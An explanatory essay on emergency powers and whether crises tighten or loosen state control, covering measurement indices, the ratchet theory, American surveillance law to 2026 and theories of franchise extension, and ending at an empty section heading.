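# Do Crises Tighten or Loosen State Control? Emergency Powers and Political Stability in the AI Transition

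## What are emergency powers, and what counts as tighter or looser control?

Emergency powers are powers that a government may use only in a crisis. They typically allow the executive (the president or prime minister, and the ministers and agencies under them) to restrict travel and public meetings, censor the press, search homes without a warrant and use soldiers inside the country. A government may hold these powers under the constitution or ordinary statutes, or it may claim them as inherent in its office, without a written grant. A state of emergency is the formal declaration that brings them into effect.

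A crisis is an event or condition that threatens lives, public order or the government's survival and seems to demand fast action. Familiar examples include war, rebellion, terrorist attacks, earthquakes and epidemics. Someone has to judge whether the threat is serious enough to declare an emergency, and most constitutions with emergency provisions leave that declaration to one person, the head of state.

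Nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency* by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024). Their chapter *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* traces the first modern provisions to France in 1795. Spain and the new Latin American states copied the French model, and many more countries adopted provisions of their own after the end of colonial rule and, later, of the Soviet Union. Of the seventeen countries that have dropped their provisions, only Austria has never put any back. Emergency provisions spread together with constitutional government because they make sense only where something normally limits the executive. An absolute monarch already holds every power they could give him.

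The permitted grounds for declaring an emergency have also widened. About 7 percent of emergency constitutions named disasters in 1950, and about 38 percent did by 2017. Over the same years, the share naming war rose from 32 to 49 percent, and the share using the broad phrase "general danger" rose from 17 to 26 percent.

Governments use these provisions often. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. (The introduction to the same book gives the same number for 1985 to 2019, so it is best read as a minimum.) At the beginning of May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency, and several other governments were acting under emergency conditions without any declaration.

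### The four parts of state control

Whether crises "tighten" state control depends on what the phrase covers. It covers at least four things:

- the scope of state power, meaning what the state may do at all, such as conscripting people, rationing food or closing a border;
- executive discretion, meaning how freely the president or prime minister decides, without asking parliament first or answering to a court afterwards;
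- limits on civil liberties, meaning how far the state restricts speech, movement, assembly, privacy and the like;
- state capacity, meaning the practical ability to carry out and enforce decisions.

People usually treat these as one thing, and in many crises they do rise together, but they can also move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical country at war, parliament passes a law that lets the state seize trucks and direct workers into factories, which widens the scope of state power. Because members distrust the prime minister, the law also moves control of military spending from him to a parliamentary committee, which reduces executive discretion. Censors start reading the newspapers, which limits civil liberties. Then the army loses the eastern provinces, where orders from the capital no longer have any effect, so state capacity falls. The war has tightened control through wider scope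 and censorship, but loosened it by reducing discretion and capacity. There is no sensible way to add these changes up, so we can say whether control tightened only if we specify which part we mean.

The parts of control have also moved in different directions in real states. The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users’ Manual*, the handbook to a widely used set of democracy scores, describes how most Western European rulers built state power in the nineteenth century. Through a series of political crises and reforms, they granted rights to political participation, including elections and assemblies that could review policy. In the same bargains, they extended the state's right and capacity to tax, regulate and mobilize people. The state's scope and capacity grew while executive discretion shrank.

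State control can become "looser" because citizens gain freedom or because the state loses capacity. Argentina is an example of the first. Its military junta fell in June 1982, after six years of state terrorism, economic decline and defeat in the Falklands war. An interim government negotiated with the main parties, voters chose among competing candidates in October 1983, and Raúl Alfonsín took office as president that December. Argentines had gained the power to choose and remove their rulers. Lebanon between 1978 and 1986 is an example of the second. Civil war and foreign intervention at times reduced the central government's reach to a few square blocks of Beirut. The state controlled less, but militias and foreign armies filled the space, and it would be odd to call the people living under them freer.

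Whether control appears to tighten or loosen also depends on when it is measured. Nearly every emergency looks like a tightening if the week before the declaration is compared with the week after, and measuring from the peak makes nearly every emergency that ends look like a loosening. It is more informative to compare the years before the crisis with the years after it. If state power rises during the crisis and then falls only part of the way back, the pattern is called a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

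### Democracy scores and rights indices

Most cross-country studies measure state control with a few standard datasets, each of which tracks some parts of it well and misses others.

Polity is the older of the two main democracy measures. *Polity V Annual Time-Series, 1800-2018* (Marshall and Gurr 2020) covers every independent country with more than 500,000 people, 167 of them in 2018. Coders give each country up to ten points for democratic features and up to ten for autocratic ones, then subtract the second total from the first, so the score runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). The points depend on how the chief executive comes to office, how open political competition is, and how far other institutions constrain the chief executive. Constraints carry the most weight, with four of the ten democracy points and three of the ten autocracy points. Polity therefore mostly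 measures executive discretion and political competition. It contains no coded data on civil liberties, so a government could impose curfews and search homes without changing its score if it left parliament and elections alone.

Polity coders record the regime in place on 31 December, so an emergency that begins in March and ends in October may not show up in the data. The public series also stops in 2018, so studies of the pandemic need another source. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs the project, lost its US government funding in February 2020 and has held back updates since.

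The worst problem arises when central authority collapses, as in Lebanon. Polity's coders then enter a special code instead of a score. Statistical work needs an unbroken series, so the project also publishes polity2, which converts that code to a "neutral" 0. Suppose a dictatorship scores −7 and then disintegrates in a civil war. Its polity2 score rises to 0, seven points toward democracy, in the year its citizens lose whatever protection they had. Plümper and Neumayer (2010), in *The Level of Democracy during Interregnum Periods*, argue that such scores lack face validity, meaning they do not even look like measurements of democracy, and urge researchers to check their results against alternative codings. A study of crises that uses polity2 without such a check can count a state's collapse as liberalization.

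V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy, a project at the University of Gothenburg) uses finer-grained measures. Its dataset goes back to 1789, and version 16, released in March 2026, has 273 indicators coded by country experts (V-Dem, *Download the data*, 2026). The project uses its indicators to build five indices of democracy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of them matter most here, and *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas.

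The electoral democracy index combines five things: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, the right to vote, and freedom of expression. The project computes a weighted average of the five, then multiplies the five together, and takes the midpoint of the two results. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another in the average, but one low score keeps the product low. Suppose a hypothetical country scores a perfect 1 on everything until wartime censorship cuts freedom of expression to 0.5. Expression has a weight of one quarter, so the average falls only to 0.875, while the product falls to 0.5. The index is then about 0.69.

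The liberal democracy index combines the electoral score (P) with a second component (L), which covers individual liberty, equality before the law, and the power of courts and the legislature to constrain the executive. The project first raises P to the power 1.585, which lowers middling scores (0.5 becomes 0.33). The liberal index is then a quarter of the adjusted P, plus a quarter of L, plus half of their product. Suppose a government with a P of 1 leaves elections and the press untouched but sidelines the courts and the legislature until L drops from 1 to 0.5. The liberal index falls from 1 to about 0.63, while the electoral index stays the same. The liberal index is usually the better measure for emergencies because they shift power toward the executive long before the next election.

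V-Dem warns that its electoral index lags because experts rate election-specific indicators only in election years, which limits how far a country's score can drop from one year to the next. The 2025 score of the United States, for example, still rests partly on the 2024 election. Researchers who rely on this index alone can therefore be late in detecting the onset of autocratization (a substantial decline in a country's democratic institutions, whether or not it ends in dictatorship).

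Rights indices directly measure how governments treat people. The two used most often in research on emergencies come from the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards. Their physical integrity index covers torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. Their empowerment index covers freedoms such as movement, speech, religion and political participation. The distinction is useful because an emergency can affect one without affecting the other. For example, a strict curfew during an epidemic lowers empowerment even if no one is tortured.

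State capacity is the part of state control that democracy scores and rights indices measure worst. Polity has a separate variable for it, which records whether less than 10 percent, 10 to 25 percent or more than 25 percent of a country's territory lies outside the government's effective authority. If the share exceeds 50 percent, Polity treats the state as having failed. But the variable covers only 2000 onward, which leaves out most of the wars and collapses a historian would want to compare.

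### The Index of Emergency Powers

The Index of Emergency Powers (INEP) measures what a country's constitution would permit in an emergency, whereas democracy scores measure how the country is governed. Bjørnskov and Voigt introduced the index in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018) and in a later book applied it to 351 constitutions, past and present. Three of its six components cover how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the other three cover what it gains by doing so. Coders score each component from 0 (tight limits on the executive) to 1 (no effective limits), and the index is the unweighted average of the six scores.

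The right-hand column below is an invented constitution.

| Component | What earns the top score | What earns 0 | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The government may declare alone | The legislature or a court declares | 1 |
| Approval | Nobody else need approve | The legislature or a court must approve | 0.5 |
| Grounds | "Internal security" or "general danger" | Only war and natural disasters | 1 |
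| Parliament | The government may dissolve it | No dissolution during an emergency | 0 |
| Rights | The government may suspend all of them | The government may suspend none | 0.5 |
| Media and property | Seizure without due compensation | No censorship and no such seizure | 0.5 |

Ease of declaring comes to (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83, and powers gained comes to (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33. The overall INEP is the average of all six scores, 3.5 / 6 = 0.58. The scores of 0.5 keep the arithmetic simple. Real coders mostly work in thirds or choose between 0 and 1. Bjørnskov and Voigt call the ease-of-declaring score the Cost INEP and the powers-gained score the Benefit INEP. The first name is easy to misread, because a high Cost INEP means that an emergency is easy for the government to declare.

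A score of 0.58 is high compared with the average of 0.31. Ghana's independence constitution of 1957 scores 0.14, its successor of 1969 scores 0.51, and Hungary's constitution of 2011 scores 0.71. The overall score can mislead because different combinations of the two halves can produce the same total. If the halves of the invented case were swapped, so that declaring an emergency scored 0.33 and powers gained scored 0.83, the total would still be 0.58, but the government would struggle to declare an emergency and could do almost anything once it had. Users of the index therefore need to look at the two halves separately.

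The INEP has other limits. Its six components carry equal weight because, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt, no accepted theory ranks them. None of the six measures how long an emergency may last or who can end it, so a sunset clause (a rule that ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it) does not change the score. The index also leaves out statutes. Bjørnskov and Voigt argue that statutes do not really bind governments, which can change them quickly. This argument is persuasive, but less so where the government lacks a majority in parliament.

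Most importantly, the index measures what constitutions say, not how governments behave. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31, which would be hard to explain if the index measured behavior. One explanation in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* is that autocrats overstep the written limits without political consequences. Still, the text seems to matter somewhat, since countries take longer to return to normal where an emergency declaration adds more to the executive's power.

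### Terms for the AI transition

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems take over much of the work, decision-making and security tasks that people now do. A transition model is a structured account, in words or equations, of how factors such as political stability, governance and AI capability lead to different outcomes. For example, the EA Crux Project's *AI Transition Model* is a causal diagram that runs from root factors through scenarios to outcomes.

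Political stability means a low chance that violence or unlawful means will remove the government or destroy public order. By this definition, a government losing an election and leaving office is not a sign of instability, and a dictatorship can be stable for decades. A stability threshold is a level of political stability below which a model changes its rules for freedom or governance. For example, a model might score stability from 0 to 1 and let the executive restrict access to powerful AI systems without parliament's consent whenever the score falls below 0.4 (these numbers are invented). Such a rule gives the executive more discretion and limits what citizens may do, but it does not increase the state's capacity to enforce the restriction, and an unstable country may lack that capacity.

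## Why might a crisis tighten state control?

Governments tend to gain control in a crisis because they can act faster and more secretly than parliaments or courts, because frightened citizens accept limits they would otherwise reject, and because some leaders use the emergency to get powers they already wanted. These reasons don't explain why control would stay high after the danger has passed, which is usually attributed to the agencies, budgets and legal precedents that a crisis leaves behind.

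### Speed and secrecy

A president can sign an order immediately, while a parliament has to schedule a debate, hear objections and vote, and a court can act only after someone brings a case. When people would die during a two-day delay, this speed is a good reason to let the executive decide. The executive also runs the army and the intelligence services, so it usually knows more about the threat than anyone else, and an open debate might reveal that knowledge to the enemy.

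*Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) describes two views of how the US Constitution should apply in an emergency. On the accommodation view, power should shift from the states to the federal government and from Congress and the courts to the president, and judges should relax constitutional rights until the danger passes. On the strict enforcement view, judges should apply the same rules as in peacetime, because those rules already let the government restrict rights when it has a strong enough reason. In practice, American institutions have mostly followed the accommodation view. The paper notes that Congress and the courts deferred to the president more during most major wars than in peacetime.

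Vermeule (2008) points out that executives usually receive new authority in emergencies, and that the question is whether they receive more than rational legislators would provide. More executive power is therefore not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

The argument from speed justifies emergency powers only until the legislature has had time to debate. It supports letting a president close the airports on the day of an attack, but not keeping them under presidential orders a year later. The argument from secrecy has no such time limit, because a government can go on claiming that information is too sensitive to share, and outsiders have little way to check.

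### Fear and the rally behind leaders

Many citizens welcome this shift of power rather than resist it. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms for the health and well-being of the whole society, and the researchers counted any answer above 5 as willing. At the beginning of the pandemic, 77 percent were willing on average. The share was highest in China (83 percent) and lowest in Japan (42 percent), and it was about 61 percent in the United States.

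To find out whether fear caused this willingness, the researchers ran an experiment inside a survey of 13,352 people in seven countries in the spring of 2020. They showed a random half of the respondents how quickly an unchecked epidemic grows, what overwhelmed hospitals look like, and how social distancing could slow the spread. They left respondents in China out of the experiment because the outbreak there was already under control. The material made people more worried about health. Using the random assignment to isolate the effect of that extra worry, the researchers estimate that it raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 16 percentage points, a figure that is different from the raw gap between the two groups.

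Support for relaxing democratic rights and procedures also rose, by about 14 points, and willingness to download a contact-tracing app rose by about 22. Respondents were then to say how many of every 100 pandemic deaths a policy of tracking everyone's phone would have to prevent before they would support it. The average answer in the comparison group was 55, and the extra worry lowered it by about 14.

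Alsan and colleagues checked the result with a natural experiment, which uses an event outside anyone's control to separate cause from coincidence. They ran a weekly survey in 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021 and compared changes in people's answers with short-term swings in the local death rate. When these swings raised health worries by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ), willingness to give up one's own rights rose by 10.5 points and willingness to accept government control of the media by 17.4. This method is more open to doubt than the experiment, because a wave of deaths may change opinions for reasons other than fear. But it tracks real events over ten months, and both methods lead to the same conclusion.

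People also became less willing to sacrifice their rights as cases dropped. By mid-June 2020, their willingness had fallen by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation. So fear alone cannot keep emergency powers in place for years, but it can lead people to do things that stay in effect after the fear fades. For example, someone who installs a tracking app during a frightening week in April may still have it on their phone in September.

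Some people are less willing than others. The poorest quarter of people by income were 14 points less willing than the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than White Americans. South Koreans who had fled North Korea, or whose close relatives had, were much less willing than other South Koreans. One explanation is that people value their rights more when they have seen what a state can do with unchecked power, or when they have few other ways to influence it.

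Fear had a similar effect after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Shortly afterwards, Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, surveyed a national sample of Americans about trading civil liberties for safety. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties, but the effect depended on trust, and people who distrusted the government were less willing to make the trade. Because the sense of threat was not randomly assigned, some other trait might explain both the fear and the weaker support for liberties. The pandemic experiment makes a causal reading more plausible.

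Still, most Americans were unwilling to give up civil liberties for more security, even though 84 percent were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, according to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), a press release on the Davis and Silver survey. In *Negative Liberty*, Davis later disputed the common belief that fear had made the public acquiesce.

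The two surveys asked about different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 77 percent who were willing to sacrifice rights in 2020. The pandemic question was broad and mentioned the well-being of the whole society, while Davis and Silver asked people to choose between security and particular liberties. People generally seem to agree more readily to "sacrifice" than to a specific search or wiretap, so a single percentage for the public's willingness to trade away liberty does not mean much.

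Leaders also usually become more popular in a crisis. Political scientists call this the rally effect. In 1970, John Mueller described it and found that approval of American presidents jumps after sudden international events that directly involve the country. In Gallup polls, President George W. Bush's approval rose from 51 percent just before September 11 to 90 percent less than two weeks after it. One explanation is patriotism, since people want to stand by their country and the president represents it. Another is that opposition politicians stop criticizing the president, so voters hear fewer reasons to disapprove. If the second explanation is right, the rally should fade when the opposition starts arguing again.

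The two explanations are compatible, and the rally is temporary under both. Bush's approval was back below 60 percent by January 2003. But laws passed during a rally can outlast it. Forty-five days after the attacks, Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers and which only one senator had voted against. If Davis and Silver are right that trust matters, a rally may also lead people to consent to more control under the same threat, because more of them trust the government.

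### Crises as pretexts

Leaders can use a crisis, even an exaggerated or imaginary one, to obtain powers they wanted for other reasons. In August 1964, President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Historians now believe that the second attack never happened. Within days, Congress passed a resolution authorizing Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia, with two votes against, both in the Senate. His officials had drafted a similar resolution months earlier.

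Johnson may well have believed the first reports. Pretexts are hard to identify because sincere and cynical leaders often ask for the same power on the same evidence. The difference tends to appear later, for example when a government uses emergency powers granted after an earthquake to censor stories about corruption, or keeps arresting rivals after the rebels have surrendered.

An old proposal that suddenly passes is weaker evidence of a pretext than it seems. Posner and Vermeule (2004), replying to the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet, argue that mainstream support for stronger security measures may come from people reassessing the tradeoffs, without panic or deception. A wiretapping rule that seemed too intrusive in August can seem worthwhile in October because people have learned that the threat is larger than they thought. This is a fair point about voters, but a government that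 asks for powers unrelated to the new threat may still be using the threat as a pretext. Finding out how common pretexts are requires cross-country studies of declared emergencies rather than single cases.

### The ratchet and the displacement effect

Speed, fear and pretexts explain why state control rises in a crisis. The claim that control then falls only part of the way back was first made about public spending, and it predates most research on emergencies.

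In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman observed that British government spending had grown in steps, from roughly an eighth of national product before the First World War to roughly a quarter in the 1920s. They argued that voters' idea of a tolerable tax burden holds spending down in normal times, but that a war forces taxes up and people get used to the new rates. When peace returns, the government can spend part of the money on other things. They called this the displacement effect. They added that wars reveal social problems, such as the poor health of army recruits, which people then expect the government to fix.

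The economic historian Robert Higgs turned this into a broader theory of state power in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how American government grew through two world wars and the Great Depression. He describes five stages: normal government, rapid expansion, full emergency control, retrenchment, and a new normal in which government is larger than it would have been without the crisis. During the retrenchment after each world war, the United States demobilized its armies and dropped most, but not all, of its economic controls.

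Higgs gives several reasons. The public demands action, and governments prefer forms of action that hide their cost. Drafting a soldier, for example, adds less to the budget than paying enough to attract a volunteer, but the soldier bears the difference. When the crisis ends, the officials and businesses that gained from the new programs lobby to keep them. By then, courts have also approved the new powers, so later governments can cite the rulings, and people's beliefs about what the state may properly do have changed.

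Laws passed in a crisis can outlast it, and governments can use them for purposes nobody had in mind at the time. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War. In March 1933, with the country at peace, President Franklin Roosevelt cited it when he closed every bank in the United States. Employers still deduct income tax from each paycheck, a practice Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War.

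To measure a ratchet, we need to know what would have happened without the crisis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government's spending stands at 100 on some index and grows by 2 a year. A five-year crisis begins, spending peaks at 180, and spending settles at 125 when the crisis ends. Without the crisis, it would have reached 110 by then, so the ratchet is 125 − 110 = 15, rather than the full rise of 25.

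If spending then resumes its growth of 2 a year from 125, the gap stays at 15 and the crisis has permanently raised the level of spending. If the legislature freezes spending at 125, the old trend reaches 125 after seven and a half years and the ratchet disappears. The result also depends heavily on the assumed trend. If spending would have grown by 5 a year without the crisis, it would have reached 125 anyway, and there would be no ratchet.

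Statistical tests of the displacement effect have produced mixed results. The political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson, in *War Making and State Making* (1985), examined long records of spending and taxation in Britain, France, Japan and the United States. They found lasting increases after global wars, such as the two world wars, but not after interstate wars in general. The economist Richard Bird, in *The "Displacement Effect": A Critical Note* (1972), argued that much of the apparent displacement was temporary. The answer depends partly on how researchers estimate the trend, because no one can observe what Britain would have spent in 1925 without the First World War, and each country has fought only a few wars of that size. The evidence seems good enough to say that very large wars have sometimes raised spending for decades, but not that every crisis does.

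Higgs also objects that spending is a poor measure of state power. Rent controls and conscription barely show up in a budget. A ratchet in spending would also be weak evidence about executive discretion or civil liberties, which is why much of the debate since 2001 has been about surveillance law.

### American surveillance law since 2001

Before September 11, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally required the government to get a warrant from a secret court before wiretapping suspected spies or terrorists inside the United States. The PATRIOT Act made several kinds of surveillance easier. Cautious legislators attached a sunset clause that would end sixteen of its provisions in December 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent in 2006.

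Bush had also secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some messages without the court's approval. *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. Congress responded by giving this kind of collection a legal basis, most importantly through Section 702 of FISA, which it passed in 2008. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies obtain the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The secret court reviews the general rules once a year. The program has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The agencies also collect Americans' communications with those targets, and the FBI can search the collected data for specific Americans.

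Congress has also taken some powers back, so the expansion described so far is not always permanent. In 2013, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans under a provision of the PATRIOT Act. Congress banned this bulk collection in 2015 and let the provision expire in March 2020.

Section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026. Some legislators from both parties wanted officials to get court approval before searching the database for an American. Intelligence officials replied that this would make the program less effective and endanger national security. Congress could not agree, so it passed two short extensions in one month. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes a House bill, passed by 235 votes to 191, that would have renewed the power until 2029 with closer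 review of searches and criminal penalties for misuse. House members had combined it with an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, and the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the House rejected another short extension on June 11, by 218 votes to 198. Section 702 lapsed the next day.

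The surveillance continued despite the lapse. As *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains, the court approves certifications for collection a year at a time, and the law allows collection to continue until the current certification expires. The court had approved the latest one in March, so companies must keep handing over data until March 2027. In November, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but warned that companies might start to refuse.

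Secrecy has also affected the debate over renewal. In the same March ruling, the court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals and records the law requires. The administration had to publish the ruling or a summary by September 13. In late October, two senators complained that it still had not done so and accused it of withholding information from Congress and the public while seeking renewal.

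Section 702 has strong defenders. The government claims that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from it (NPR, *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). Senior Democrats joined the push to renew it before the new Congress met (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). More than two dozen advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to keep it out of the annual defense bill and other must-pass bills. In their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, the groups also warn that AI is making Americans' data cheaper to analyze. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the defense bill.

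The result is a partial ratchet. The scope of surveillance is wider than it was in August 2001, and Americans' privacy is weaker in at least one respect, since the FBI can search a large database for their messages without a warrant. Executive discretion rose sharply when Bush acted alone, then fell when Congress gave the court a role and set expiry dates, but it is still greater than under the old rule of a warrant for each target. Some of the change would probably have come without September 11. By the 2000s, foreigners' emails to one another were passing through American companies' servers, which Congress could hardly have planned for when it passed the 1978 law. This underlying trend poses the same problem as the trend of 110 in the invented example, except that nobody can put a number on it.

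### Is there a general ratchet for civil liberties?

Posner and Vermeule accept that executive power rises in emergencies, but they argue that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that would let it rise and then stop it from falling. A legislature can repeal a power it granted, and judges who deferred to the executive during a war can stop deferring when it ends.

They also think the theory makes implausible assumptions about the people who agree to emergency measures. If powers reliably outlast emergencies, legislators should know this, and they could grant less power in the first place or attach an end date, as Congress did in 2001.

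Posner and Vermeule's third objection is that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies does. Some trends also run the other way, most notably the growth of individual rights. In 1918, a court sentenced the socialist leader Eugene Debs to ten years in prison for an antiwar speech. Opponents of the Iraq war in 2003 could say much harsher things without going to prison. This change would be hard to explain if every emergency since 1918 had permanently reduced free speech.

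Even if the ratchet is real, it might not be bad, since an emergency can reveal that the old powers were too weak. Posner and Vermeule also reject an optimistic version of the theory, in which repeated emergencies push governments toward greater liberty.

Repealing a law in the United States is as hard as passing one, because both normally require the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. All three may agree on a new power in the month after an attack, but five years later any one of them can block its repeal. The president, who holds the power, has an obvious reason to do so. If this is why powers persist, they should persist mainly where they have no end date. American surveillance law partly fits this prediction. The fourteen provisions that Congress made permanent needed no further vote to continue, while the phone-records provision and Section 702 both lapsed when Congress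 failed to agree.

The argument about rational legislators is weaker where governments act in secret. Most members of Congress could not weigh the long-term cost of Bush's surveillance program in 2001, because they did not know it existed. Politicians may also care less about the long term than the argument assumes. They expect voters to blame them much more for another attack next year than for a loss of privacy in twenty years.

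The growth of rights does not rule out a ratchet. Rights might have grown faster without emergencies, just as spending in the invented example would have risen without a crisis. But if any outcome is compatible with a ratchet, given a suitable guess about the trend, the theory becomes very hard to test.

A 2010 Crooked Timber blog post on proposals to stop reading terrorism suspects their rights takes the middle position that the ratchet in civil liberties is real in the United States but apparently absent elsewhere. Other countries had also restricted liberties, but without the same continuous pressure, and there had been notable steps in the opposite direction. If this is right, the cause lies more in American politics and institutions than in crises themselves, and twenty-five years of American surveillance law cannot show what a crisis will do in another country.

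## Why might a crisis loosen state control?

A crisis can also force rulers to give up power. They may do so because a revolt has become likely, because they need soldiers and taxes for a war, or because part of the ruling group has turned against the rest. In each case, other people may gain a say in decisions that the rulers used to make alone. A crisis can also loosen control by wrecking state capacity, as Lebanon's civil war did, and then perhaps nobody gains.

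### Why rulers give power away for good

In the nineteenth century, rich elites in Britain and other Western countries gave the vote to poorer people, who went on to tax them. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Their second model, in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000, final version 2001), adds recessions and coups.

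Both models have two groups, a rich elite that holds power and a poorer majority. In normal times, the majority puts up with this because a revolt would destroy property and people would lose their income. They have less to lose in a recession, since someone who has already lost his job gives up little by joining an uprising. The elite sees the danger and chooses a response, and the majority then decides whether to revolt.

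The elite's cheapest response is usually to pay people off, for example with subsidized bread or cash. But once the crisis passes and people are back at work, the elite has no reason to keep paying. People know this during the crisis, so they don't believe a promise of payments in later years. Giving them the vote solves this problem because poorer voters can then set taxes themselves, after the crisis as well as during it.

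The numbers in this example are invented, and each is a total over ten years. The majority would gain 40 from a revolt. In normal times they would also lose 60, leaving them 20 worse off, so they don't revolt. In a crisis they would lose only 30, leaving them 10 better off. The elite would lose everything in a revolt, so it must either offer the majority something worth at least 10 or use force.

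Suppose the elite can pay the majority at most 4 in any one year, and the crisis lasts a year. A single payment of 4 is not enough to placate the majority. Ten yearly payments, totaling 40, would be more than enough, but the majority expects only the first. Extending the vote would cost the elite 25, because the new voters will raise its taxes, and repression would cost it 35, so it extends the vote. If repression cost 15, the elite would repress instead, and the same crisis would tighten state control.

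The theory also implies, surprisingly, that the elite is less likely to grant the vote where crises are frequent. Suppose each of the nine later years has a probability *q* of being a crisis year, and the elite pays only in those years. The most the majority can expect is 4 now plus 9 × 4 × *q* later, or 4 + 36*q*, which reaches 10 when *q* is one sixth. If crises are rarer than that, payments cannot prevent a revolt. If *q* is one half, the majority could expect up to 22, so the elite can keep the peace with smaller payments worth 10 in all, which costs it much less than granting the vote.

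Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain imperial Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. The threat of unrest there was constant, and the elite responded with a welfare state. German men could vote for a national parliament after 1870, but it could not appoint ministers. Britain and France had weaker labor movements, yet they extended the vote. The explanation is ingenious, though three countries could fit many theories. Anyone using the formal results should also read Acemoglu and Robinson's (2018) correction to the article, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*.

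The cost of repression matters as much as the crisis does, which is one reason to ask how automation would change it. In the second model, the elite represses if paying for an army would cost each elite member less than democracy would take from them. Repression is therefore likely in very unequal countries, where the rich have a lot to lose. In fairly equal countries, small payments are enough to prevent a revolt. The elite is most likely to extend the vote in countries with intermediate inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson mention El Salvador in 1932 and Indonesia in 1965 as cases of repression.

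Rulers who fear revolt can sometimes keep political power by handing over something else that they cannot easily take back. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared communist revolt. The reforms made peasants permanently better off without giving them power over the government, and neither country became a democracy for decades.

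Promises are also a problem in a democracy, because the majority cannot credibly promise the rich that taxes will stay low. A recession reduces what the rich would lose by staging a coup, so they may seize power while they have the chance. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, lost democracy to a coup in 1930, regained it in 1946, and then alternated between democracy and dictatorship until 1983. In this theory, the same recession can bring down either a dictatorship or a democracy.

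### How well does the theory fit?

The idea that rulers extend the vote to prevent revolution fits Britain fairly well. Riots and protests broke out repeatedly in the two decades before the Reform Act of 1832. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform, told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted to make revolution unnecessary. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," he said. The act increased the electorate to 813,000 people and left about 23 million without a vote.

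In the 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but most of the House of Commons saw no need for it. Then a sharp downturn caused widespread hardship, and in July 1866 crowds rioted in Hyde Park. Parliament passed a second Reform Act the next year, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

Russell's failures in the 1850s are better evidence than Grey's speech because they show that Parliament did not pass such proposals when there was little unrest. A politician trying to win over nervous landowners, as Grey was, would talk about revolution whether or not he expected one.

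Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations: elites came to believe in a wider franchise, the middle class pushed for it, or factions within the elite competed for new supporters. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but think the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer men got the vote. The act of 1867 is hard to assign to one cause, because a Conservative government passed it after a Liberal bill had failed, and both parties had reason to want the new voters' gratitude.

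Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory more broadly in *Workers of the World Unite!* (2014), using European data from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat of revolution in each country by revolutionary events in its neighbors, and found that countries were more likely to extend the vote when the threat was higher. This measure helps separate the threat from a country's own politics, although ideas about democracy cross borders along with news of a revolution. Droughts provide a cleaner test because they leave people with less to lose by revolting, for reasons unrelated to politics.

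Two of the theory's simplifying assumptions seem especially doubtful. The first is that a revolt always succeeds and people who stay at home get nothing from it, so everyone has a reason to join. But someone who hides during the fighting will usually enjoy the new government's policies anyway, which makes revolts harder to start than the model implies. The second assumption, which appears only in the first model, is that nobody can take the vote back. French men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, but a law of 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the next year.

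### War, taxes and the vote

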